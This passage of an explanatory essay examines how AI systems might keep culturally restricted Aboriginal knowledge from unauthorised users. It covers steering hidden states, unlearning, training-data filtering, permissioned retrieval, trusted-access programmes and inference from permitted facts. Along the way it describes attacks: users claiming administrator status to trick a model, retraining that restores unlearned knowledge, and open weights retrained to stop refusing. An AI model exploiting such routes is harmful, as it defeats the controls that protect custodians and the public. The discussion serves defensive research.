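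This could cover knowledge in the original training data, which adapters cannot separate out. But it depends on labels, so if a blog retells a restricted story and nobody has labelled the page, the story can go into the ordinary weights. The two groups of weights are also less separate than an adapter and its base model, because they are trained together and each may come to rely on the other. Switching off an adapter cannot damage the base model, which was complete before the adapter existed.

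A custodian would have to identify the restricted pages before training began. For a large model, that means searching training data that the developer may not have disclosed.

### Permit and a model's internal states

Some researchers try to change how a model uses its stored knowledge for each user, instead of separating that knowledge. As a model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions with and without a statement of the user's permissions, then subtracted one hidden state from the other to see what the statement had changed.

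The changes lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, 17 directions did. Related permissions pushed the hidden states in similar directions, and stronger permissions pushed them further.

Permit therefore adjusts the hidden state only within a small set of directions. The more successful of its two versions works like this:

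z = R h

new h = h + α Rᵀ (W z + b − z)

Here h is the hidden state. R picks out the directions related to permissions, giving the shorter list z. For each permission, training finds two small sets of numbers, W and b, which are used to replace z with a version suited to the user. Rᵀ converts the difference between the two versions back to the full hidden state, and α controls how strongly the adjustment applies. Restricted information still leaked when α was low, and a high α also suppressed facts the user was allowed to have. A value of about 0.5 worked best.

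The researchers tested Permit on medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents from a healthcare system, with four levels of permission for each of four roles. In the table, leakage is the share of answers that revealed something the user was not allowed to know. The F1 score measures, out of 1, how accurately and completely the answers gave permitted facts. ControlNet is an earlier method that also changes a model's internal states.

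| Method | Llama leakage | Llama F1 | Qwen leakage | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Permissions in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

Permit also held up fairly well when users tried to trick the Llama model, for example by telling it to pretend that they were administrators. The model leaked in 1.0% of these cases, compared with 14.0% when the permissions were only in the prompt. The weights that Permit adds amount to less than 0.002% of the model's own. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* proposes a related method that steers hidden states without training.

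In these tests, the restricted facts were in documents that the system gave the model, so the results do not show that Permit can protect knowledge stored in a model's weights. Removing the forbidden fields before the model read them would have been simpler. Permit would be most useful where that is impossible, for instance because permitted and forbidden facts are in the same sentence. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using Permit to strengthen existing access controls, not to replace them.

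### Do separate parts suit cultural rules?

Separate parts fit cultural protocols better than a single secret key like SudoLM's. The surrounding software selects which parts to switch on, so access can depend on the season and the purpose of a request as well as the person making it. A community could also train a module on its own computers and keep it there. If the custodians changed their minds, they could remove everything the model had learned from their recordings by deleting the module.

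Withdrawal works only while the custodians know where every copy is. Shi and colleagues put FlexOlmo's weights online for anyone to download. If a community released its module this way, it could ask people to stop using the module but could not make them delete their copies.

Overlapping rules are a bigger obstacle. Suppose an archive has ten families and sorts its records in four ways:

- for women, for men or for both
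- for one of the ten families or for any family
- for initiated people only or for anyone
- for one of two seasons or for the whole year

That makes 3 × 11 × 2 × 3 = 198 possible security domains. Suppose also that each person has rights through both their mother's and their father's families. An initiated woman could use 24 of these domains at once, but Activate failed with more than two.

Union would give her a single adapter trained on all 24. There are 45 possible pairs of families, so the archive would need 45 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 360 adapters to cover every pair, gender, initiation status and season. That is far below the theoretical maximum for 198 domains, but changes would require a lot of retraining. A story that belongs to one family and has no other restriction would be in the training data for 72 adapters, and the archive would have to retrain all of them if the family withdrew it.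 It would have to do something similar after a death, when a family should avoid recordings it used to share.

Many of the 198 domains would also contain very little text. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, whereas a family's restricted material might be three stories and a song. It would usually be easier to store such documents outside the model and retrieve them for the people allowed to read them.

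None of these additions affects what the base model has already learned. If it learned about a ceremony from a digitised book, a user with no adapters may still get an answer about the ceremony. That answer would even count as a relevant response under Jayaraman and colleagues' definition, because the shared weights belong to no domain. Bhatt and colleagues' proposed rule has the same gap, since it covers only the documents a company uses for fine-tuning and takes the public model as given. Shi and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by making sure the private collections did not overlap with the public one. Custodians cannot do that for a book already in fifty libraries, so protecting its contents would require changing the base model or its training data.

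## Can restricted knowledge be removed from a model or kept out of training?

If a model has learned about a restricted ceremony from a digitised book, its developer can try to remove that knowledge, which is called unlearning. The developer can also leave the book out of the next model's training data, which is called data filtering. Researchers have worked on both methods mainly to keep hazardous knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon, from every user.

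### Three ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep.

The most direct method runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Training normally reduces the loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Here the developer tries to increase the loss on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set, by minimising

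total loss = loss on retain set − loss on forget set

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an answer in the forget set. The loss on that answer is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If training lowers the probability to 0.01, this loss rises to about 4.6, and the total loss falls by about 4.5. A related method trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on text from the forget set.

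Other methods scramble the model's hidden states. In representation misdirection (RMU), training pushes the hidden states at certain layers in a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set, so the later layers get noise instead of the information they need to answer. For text from the retain set, training keeps the hidden states close to their original values.

The third approach uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first apply one of the methods above to a model, then train a new model with random weights to give the same outputs. The new model learns what the old one still shows in its outputs, but little of the knowledge the old one has stopped showing.

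### Testing whether a model has forgotten

A model that fails a direct question may still answer the same question in another form. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests this with facts from sources such as Wikidata, a public database. If a model is supposed to forget that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, for instance, a tester should also reword the question, reverse it, and ask questions that need several steps of reasoning. The tester should also check that the model still knows Einstein was a physicist.

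Dahal and colleagues scored forgetting from 0 to 1. On Llama 3 8B, an established method called NPO scored 0.635 for direct questions but only 0.209 for reversed ones, compared with 0.096 for a model that had unlearned nothing. Their method, which also trains the model to keep closely related facts, scored 1.000 for direct questions and 0.725 for reversed ones. A model that no longer says which family owns a story might therefore still name the story when asked what that family owns.

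Even a model that fails every question may still have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed that date, the weights should look just as they would if the true date had been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

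Here Y is the answer, θ is the model's original weights, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

Nobody can easily calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of events, which they randomly split into two groups. They then retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so any facts that came back in the second group must have remained in the weights. With every unlearning method they tried, accuracy on the second group returned most of the way to its original level.

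Later work mostly supports this. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a finding that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), further training can undo unlearning even when the new tasks are harmless and unrelated, so an organisation that trains a model to write better emails could accidentally restore its knowledge of a restricted story.

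Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts from a model's original training are harder to remove than facts researchers added afterwards. Some tests of unlearning use facts about invented people, which researchers have to add to the model, so these tests may overstate how well the methods work.

How much this matters depends partly on who has the weights. Users of a model on a company's servers cannot retrain it unless the company lets them. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

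### The best recent unlearning results

Lee and colleagues showed why a model's answers are poor evidence that it has forgotten something. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A fresh model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

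Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α is 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely. The researchers then used distillation to restore the damaged model's other abilities. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. But the language model in these experiments had about 100 million weights. For one of today's largest models, even 60% of the computing needed for training would be a lot to use for removing a few stories.

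Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, describe a method that needs much less compute, taking 5–20 minutes on models with 8 to 16 billion weights. They found that when a model processes specialised text about viruses, the strongest patterns in its hidden states concern common words and broad topics, while weaker patterns carry the specific facts. Established unlearning methods mainly change the strong patterns, which harms the model's general ability. Retraining also mainly changes the strong patterns, so it easily reverses the unlearning.

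RepSelect therefore shrinks the part of each change that affects the strong patterns. If a pattern is ten times as strong as the weakest one on its list, RepSelect keeps only a tenth of the change to it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly finds that lasting removal depends on which weights change rather than by how much.

The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of material, including facts about real people. Measured after retraining, RepSelect lowered the probability of the forgotten answers 4 to 40 times more than the best of five established methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average per-token probability of the forgotten biology answers was 0.017 after unlearning and only 0.033 after retraining. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge stayed within 1–2% of the original.

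RepSelect also resisted attempts to recover the knowledge through prompts alone. With two of the older methods, a model that saw five examples of the forgotten biology in its prompt answered other questions about as well as if it had unlearned nothing. With RepSelect, it got almost none of them right. Someone looking for one family's secret might have no related examples to put in a prompt anyway.

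This is the best evidence here that unlearning can last, though the retraining was fairly light, with a few hundred passages per subject. Researchers have tested filtered models much harder.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that might be relevant to weapons. Their filter had two stages:

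1. Another language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and listed their key terms. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program removed those that scored above a threshold.

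The word list flagged fewer than 10% of documents, so the classifier had relatively few to check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the unwanted topics when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably. The researchers then retrained them on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics. The models still substantially resisted learning the material after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, because the models had learned little of it in the first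 place.

The filtered models could still use the excluded material when someone supplied it. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each question with its summary. For hazardous knowledge this is a weakness, since a model with a search tool could find what its developer had left out.

### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro can still hack

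Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with computer security before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a model that anyone could download, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a small effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it was still far better at hacking than the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

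One likely reason is that Moonshot started filtering late. It says on its Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training. Moonshot removed security material from the later stages of training, but the model had already learned a lot by then. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data from the beginning.

Another reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody at Moonshot set out to teach the model to hack, and that the ability came with broad training in code. A model that understands how programs work and can run them to test its ideas may find flaws without having been trained on a guide to finding them. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks because its customers would have little use for a model that couldn't program.

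### A skill and a secret

A model cannot work out from general knowledge what one family says happened at a particular waterhole, so if the story is missing from the training data, the model should not know it unless it can infer it from related facts. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) uses the term "forget-closure" for everything a developer would have to remove along with a fact to prevent such inference. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. If they are right, a secret should be easier to keep out of a model than a skill like hacking.

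Restricted stories are harder for a classifier to find than papers about viruses. Papers about viruses share a vocabulary, and a classifier can learn from thousands of examples. A restricted story might appear in only two books and a blog, and might mention the same places, ancestors and animals as stories the community tells everyone.

Suppose 50 documents out of 500 million contain the secret, and a filter finds all 50 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would remove about 500,000 harmless documents. Losing 0.1% of the training data would hardly affect the model's general ability. But many of the lost documents would probably be about the community, so the model might know very little about its language, public art or history.

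Each document a filter misses also matters more when the knowledge is secret. A model won't learn much virology from a few papers that get through, but one clear account of a ceremony may be enough for it to learn the secret. A model often fails to remember something it has read only once, though custodians cannot count on that.

### Removal shuts out the rightful holders

If a developer completely removed the women's recording from a model, the brother and the pharmacist could no longer get its contents, but neither could the woman. Some custodians would be happy with that, since they want people to learn songs from a person and not from a machine. But it would be a loss for a woman who grew up away from her community and has nobody nearby to ask.

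Removal is also slow to reverse. Yolngu people gradually allowed some sacred designs into books and galleries. If custodians similarly chose to share a story that a developer had filtered out, the model would not know the story until the developer retrained it.

Because a filtered model can still work with text it is given, an archive could give it a transcript of the recording only when the woman asks about it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest much the same for hazardous biology. A company that runs its own model could connect it to specialist databases only for trusted users. Filtering would leave the model with little to reveal to anyone else, and the archive or company would decide who gets the documents.

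### Describing a secret in order to remove it

Developers can only remove knowledge from a model if they know what to remove. Sondej and colleagues used a forget set of 567 passages for biology, and O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from thousands of documents. To protect a women's song in the same way, a community would have to give the developer the song's words, and probably several paraphrases, even though the engineers might be men. Copies could end up in backups and test results, or be misdirected as the Hindmarsh Island envelopes were.

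Checking the result causes the same difficulty, because someone has to ask the model about the song and recognise a correct answer. Deeb and Roger's test would be even harder to use, because it needs many facts of the same kind, some of them for retraining, and a community might want to remove only one secret. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the custodians' questions could reveal part of the secret to the developer.

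Safety researchers have a milder version of this problem. Sondej and colleagues note that collecting hazardous text creates a risk of misuse, so they used only existing collections. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, which together would have made a convenient collection for anyone who wanted to learn the subject. But these researchers could read the material without breaking any rule, whereas a male engineer breaks the rule he is trying to enforce as soon as he reads the words of a women's song.

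Custodians may also be unable to fully describe what is restricted, because senior people may decide what is secret as they go along, as Morphy found among the Yolngu.

### Filtering without handing over the secret

Custodians could run the filter themselves. Women chosen by the community could write the word list, train a classifier on their own computers and read the doubtful cases, much as women did every job for the PARADISEC recordings. They would send the developer only the reference numbers of the documents to leave out.

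The developer would first have to let the custodians search its training data, which few companies would want to do. It might also have to lend them computers, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter ran for a day and a half on 80 specialised processors. Curious staff at the developer could then use the finished list to find the restricted documents. The custodians could make that harder by adding some harmless documents to the list.

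A simpler option is to exclude whole sources. Custodians could ask a developer to leave out a book, a website or an archive's collection without saying which parts are restricted or why. This would suit a book like Mountford's *Nomads of the Australian Desert*, since the court case already revealed that it contains secrets. But the model would miss the book's unrestricted material, and it could still learn the secrets from a review or a blog that quoted them. Excluding a source works best when there are few copies elsewhere, as with recordings that an archive has never put online.

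Custodians could help a developer find copies of a text in its training data by sending short codes instead of the text itself. A hash function turns any run of words into such a code. The same words always produce the same code, but the only practical way to recover the words from a code is to guess them and check. A passage of 100 words contains 93 overlapping runs of eight words. Custodians could send the codes for those 93 runs, and the developer could calculate codes for its training data in the same way and remove any document that matched.

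Changing one word in a copy would change at most eight codes, so a lightly edited version would still match. If someone changed every eighth word, no code would match. A translation or retelling would also go undetected, and so might a second transcription of the same song, because researchers have often spelled Aboriginal words differently.

The codes can also reveal the restricted items. If an item is a single name, an engineer could calculate the codes for thousands of likely names and see which one matches. A run of eight words is much harder to guess, but anyone who obtained the list of codes could use it to search the web for the pages that custodians wanted people to avoid. Custodians could prevent both by adding a secret key that only they hold to the calculation. But the developer could not then calculate matching codes for its training data, so the custodians would have to run the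 filter themselves.

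## What can be done by checking the user outside the model?

An archive can keep its documents outside the model, check who is asking, and supply only what that person may read. When the danger lies in what the model itself can do, AI companies check people before letting them use it or before relaxing some of its safeguards.

### How retrieval with permissions works

Suppose a woman asks an archive's assistant about a song her grandmother recorded. The system takes five steps:

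1. She logs in, and the software looks up her profile and notes the purpose and date of her request.
2. The software applies the function h to every item and lists the ones she may read.
3. It searches only those items for passages relevant to her question.
4. It gives the best passages to the model, which writes an answer.
5. It records which items it used, for whom and when.

The software should work out the user's permissions before it searches. Suppose the archive has 1,000 items and she may read 200 of them. If the software took the ten best matches from the whole archive and then removed those she may not read, it would have about two left on average, even if the archive held ten good matches she could read. A notice that it had hidden eight results would also reveal that restricted material on the subject exists.

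When all five steps work, changing or deleting an item she may not read cannot change her answer, because neither the search nor the model receives the item. Refusal training cannot guarantee this. The guarantee covers only the archive's documents, not what the model learned in training.

Companies want similar control over their files. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan to check every action a person or AI agent attempts on a document, instead of deciding once whether someone may use an application. Fixed rules set the minimum checks, and an AI system adds more when a request looks risky. It might ask for a reason, a touch of a security key or the approval of the document's owner. Asking the owner is much like an archivist phoning a custodian about a request the written rules do not settle.

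Other parts of the plan would suit an archive badly. The system treats unusual behaviour, such as opening far more files than colleagues do, as a warning sign. But a woman who has just learned which family she comes from would have good reason to open dozens of records in one evening.

### Why retrieval suits a community archive

Retrieval with permissions works like the Warumungu archive, with a model added at the end. If a family closes a recording after a death, an archivist changes one tag and the next search leaves the recording out. Adding a new initiate or a new kind of restriction also takes only an edit, whereas separate adapters might need retraining.

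If an item had the wrong tag for a week, the archive could use its record of requests to find the people who received it and tell the custodians. But a list of who asked about which ceremony is itself sensitive, and full transcripts could expose women's knowledge to a male administrator. Recording item numbers instead of the text would be safer.

The archive must also consider who runs the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it kept all traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. If an archive sent either model a transcript of a women's song, Anthropic would keep a copy for that period.

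Custodians might be happy for a woman to hear her grandmother's recording but object to a chatbot paraphrasing it. The archive could tag such items to keep them out of the assistant and show her whom to ask.

### Where the retrieval gate leaks

An assistant makes wrong permissions more harmful. In a large archive, an item with a missing tag can go unnoticed for years because nobody opens it, but a good search will find it as soon as someone asks a related question. Valente and Zalewski also warn about agents that receive all their user's permissions, which are often broader than the user's work requires. In their example, a sales assistant tries to open a confidential planning document. An older check allows this because the user and the assistant are both authorised to read sales reports. The newer check also takes into account that the user handles only one region's financial-services accounts.

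Summaries can mix items with different rules. If the software summarises everything the archive holds about a waterhole, it might draw on a women's recording, a family story and a town history. Only people entitled to all three should read that summary, for the same reason that a shared model should learn only what all its users may read. The simplest solution is to write each summary when someone asks for it, using only the items that person may read. Indexes, the lists that make searching fast, can also reveal restricted information. If the search box completes a half-typed name with one that appears only in restricted items, the user sees that name before running the search.

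Many assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations. If the woman discusses the song in March, a note about it could reappear in June when her brother uses the same tablet. Deleting the recording would not delete the note. The software should therefore store each note with the restrictions of the items it came from and check those restrictions before every use.

In a group conversation, the model should receive only what everyone present may read:

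allowed(group) = the items that h allows for every member

If the woman and her brother are both in the chat, the assistant can use the family story but not the women's recording. If a pharmacist from another town joins, it can't use the family story either. New members can often scroll back through earlier messages, so the software must also hide those or start a new conversation. Even a correct refusal can reveal something, because if the assistant says "I can't discuss that while your brother is here", the brother learns that something is being kept from him.

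### One model with two sets of safeguards

When the concern is a model's own ability, such as finding flaws in software, there may be no document to withhold. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations can apply for Mythos. Both cost the same, so customers cannot pay more to avoid the safeguards.

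A content restriction alone had caused trouble for researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the blocks on biology questions in the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology, which someone developing a vaccine may need to ask about.

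Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* checks applicants who want fewer restrictions on security work. Its three tiers cover Mythos and some of the company's other models.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Main evidence | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, plus registration details for organisations | None by default |
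| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Also proof of professional work, such as certifications, accreditation or test reports | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Also proof of authority to test such systems, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves the biology ones in place. This avoids the main weakness of SudoLM's single key, which unlocked every privileged subject at once. Some activities, including extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier.

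The programme also separates using the model from passing on what it produces. A security firm needs further approval to use the model for client work. Usually, the firm's staff review the finished report, and clients never see the model's raw output. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it finds violations. Governments can also intervene. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists earlier notices that Mythos 5 was unavailable and later that the company had restored it for some US organisations after the government lifted export controls. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported the government's decision in July.

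### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Adults can apply for Daybreak Blue on their own behalf, but OpenAI accepts applications for Daybreak Red only from organisations. The tier needed to reduce refusals depends on the model. Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol, for instance, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red. When GPT-6 Cyber launched in November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of customers would have it at first.

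OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the checks for companies. Persona, an identity-checking firm, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. Companies must use a central staff login for Red. By default, their software may send requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses they have registered.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and people who sign in to OpenAI's coding tool with a ChatGPT account must also turn it on before making a request. An approved person doing ordinary work therefore keeps the ordinary safeguards, which is closer to a rule about purpose than permanent access would be. However, the software cannot verify that someone who turns Daybreak on has an honest purpose.

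### Managed access to biological tools

For biology, the applicant's institution counts for more. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe research that fits their institutional mission. They must name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. Approval covers OpenAI's main models, but its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate application. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the model is available to organisations with business agreements and, through another route, to academic labs at US universities.

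Biosecurity researchers have proposed managed access for biological design tools. Developers would leave low-risk tools open and check the users of those most likely to help someone make a dangerous organism. Checking users is easiest when the tool runs on the developer's computers. In 2024, Google DeepMind chose a looser arrangement for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, by letting academics request the weights for non-commercial use. A developer that shares weights this way can choose who receives the tool but cannot monitor what they do with it.

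### Credentials and kinship

None of this evidence would show who may hear a women's song. A passport gives a woman's name and date of birth, but it doesn't show whether she is initiated, which country her mother's family belongs to or whether a custodian trusts her. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, but a public register of initiated women would reveal information that many communities would rather keep private.

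The two systems also use different criteria. A company checks whether an applicant is competent and unlikely to do harm, while a custodian checks whether a person has a right to the knowledge. A respected anthropologist with excellent references might satisfy the company but have no right to the knowledge. A sixteen-year-old who has been through the right ceremony might have that right but not meet the company's criteria, and would be too young for Daybreak.

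The authority behind the decision also differs. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. They can reasonably claim that authority over their own products, but not over a family's story. A company that turns down an applicant is usually just declining a customer, but an archive that refused a rightful holder would be breaking the community's rule.

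Still, an archive could borrow part of the companies' method. Anthropic and OpenAI approve an organisation, then let its administrators choose which staff get access. Custodians could similarly approve an account for certain items, perhaps with an end date. The software would only need a record of their approval. Nobody would have to enter the woman's initiation or family history in a database, and the custodians could consider things that no form covers.

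### Who is left out, and what proof costs

Formal checks favour people who work for established organisations. Independent security researchers can apply only for Anthropic's and OpenAI's lowest access tiers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers, but the programme it describes is for selected institutions.

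Verification mistakes can be hard to challenge. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff could not explain individual results. OpenAI had also found an error in its verification process and removed access from the individuals affected. They could reapply if OpenAI invited them to, but it did not promise to restore their access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

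Community checks also exclude people. Someone whose parents were taken from their families as children may not know which custodian to approach. A person who has fallen out with the custodians may have a good claim but nobody to support it. An identity document does not help with either problem, and people whose births were never registered may struggle to get one.

Proving identity also reduces privacy. An applicant may have to give an outside company a photo ID and a selfie. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reported that Anthropic says it will not train its models on identity data. But combined with monitoring, the check can link a real name to everything the person asks. Forrester's analysts warned customers that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". For a woman using a community archive, the record of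 her questions might reveal her family, her initiation and a recent death. A local archive whose staff already know her can avoid much of this by giving her a login without copying any documents.

### Shared accounts

People can share or steal a login as easily as a secret key. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or selling Daybreak access, and in August it told individual users to set up a physical security key by September. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their software's keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not accept such keys in that tier. These measures work best against thieves, because a stolen password soon becomes useless.

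These checks work less well when the account holder is willing to share. A woman can lend her brother a security key as easily as a password. Valente and Zalewski suggest a selfie check before risky actions, partly to catch people who have sold their credentials. That would confirm that she was at the computer, but her brother could be sitting beside her, or she could tell him the story afterwards. Communities have always relied on people to keep such rules themselves, and they would still have to do so with a login in place.

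### What changes when a developer releases the weights

Checks on users work only while people have to reach the model through its operator. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without an account. Nobody can check their identity, monitor their requests or withdraw their access, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. If Anthropic published the weights that Fable and Mythos share, the distinction between the two would disappear.

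User checks are also less effective when other companies release capable models openly. An applicant whom Anthropic and OpenAI both reject can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is still good at hacking even though Moonshot reduced that ability. The restricted models may be better, so the checks may still keep some abilities from some people until an open model catches up.

Retrieval is much less exposed, because publishing a model's weights does not publish documents that were never in them. Open weights can even help an archive keep its restrictions, because the archive can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending the women's transcripts to an AI company. The model does not need to be among the largest, since it mainly has to read a few passages and answer questions about them.

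## Can restricted knowledge be rebuilt from what is permitted?

An archive can check every request correctly and still fail to keep a secret, because people may be able to work it out from material they are allowed to read. This is usually called the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A language model can both supply the pieces and combine them, perhaps even when they came from different training documents.

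### When a restriction holds

The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from them, written Cn(set). Suppose a rule denies fact f to user u. Let K be everything u already knows and T everything the system has told u. The rule holds for u only if

f ∉ Cn(K ∪ T)

In words, f must not follow from K and T together.

*Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity* (Xu, 2026) lists three properties of a closure: it contains the facts it started from, adding facts never makes it smaller, and taking the closure of a closure adds nothing new. The second property means that a system cannot repair a leak by telling the user more. An answer that was safe last year may now let the user work out a secret, if they have since learned something else. In principle, a secret ten steps of reasoning away is as exposed as one a single step away. In practice, most people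 would give up long before the tenth step, but that offers less protection if a model does the reasoning for them.

Databases have a simple version of the problem. Suppose a company's payroll system gives out totals but never one person's salary. A manager asks for the total for all ten staff, which is $812,000, and then for the nine other than Priya, which is $741,000. The difference, $71,000, is Priya's salary. Neither total reveals anyone's salary alone, and a rule that every total must cover at least five people would allow both.

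Whether restricted knowledge can be rebuilt also depends on who is asking. If two colleagues are given the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own to find the other's, but an outsider given the same sum can't work out either salary. So the same sentence can leak restricted information to one person but not another, even if both are allowed to read it. The function h, which looks up a person and an item, cannot detect this. It would need to take account of everything the person has already learned, and no archive has a complete record of that.

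### Every derivation has to be broken

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use an invented family to show how a secret can survive its own removal. The secret is that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. It follows from two other facts: Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. We can add a sister, Lola, to give a second route:

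- Camila's husband is Xavier + Wyatt's father is Xavier → Camila's child is Wyatt
- Camila's daughter is Lola + Wyatt's sister is Lola → Camila's child is Wyatt

Withholding the fact about Camila's husband blocks one derivation of the secret but not the other. Protecting the secret requires withholding at least one fact from each pair. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 minimal choices, each of which withholds two facts that are harmless in themselves.

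In general, if a secret follows from m separate derivations that each use s facts, and no two derivations share a fact, there are

s × s × … × s = sᵐ

minimal choices, and each loses m facts. With three derivations of four facts, that makes 64 choices that lose three facts each. If all the derivations depend on one shared fact, withholding that fact alone is enough. But the count also assumes that nobody can rebuild the withheld facts. If a system withholds "Camila's husband is Xavier" but still says that Xavier's wife is Camila, it has achieved nothing.

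Wu and colleagues studied a set of 400 family relationships among 100 invented people, connected by 48 rules. They searched for minimal sets of facts to remove so that a given relationship could not be deduced from the rest. For more than half of the relationships, they found between 6 and 17 different sets. Removing one relationship this way could mean removing more than ten facts.

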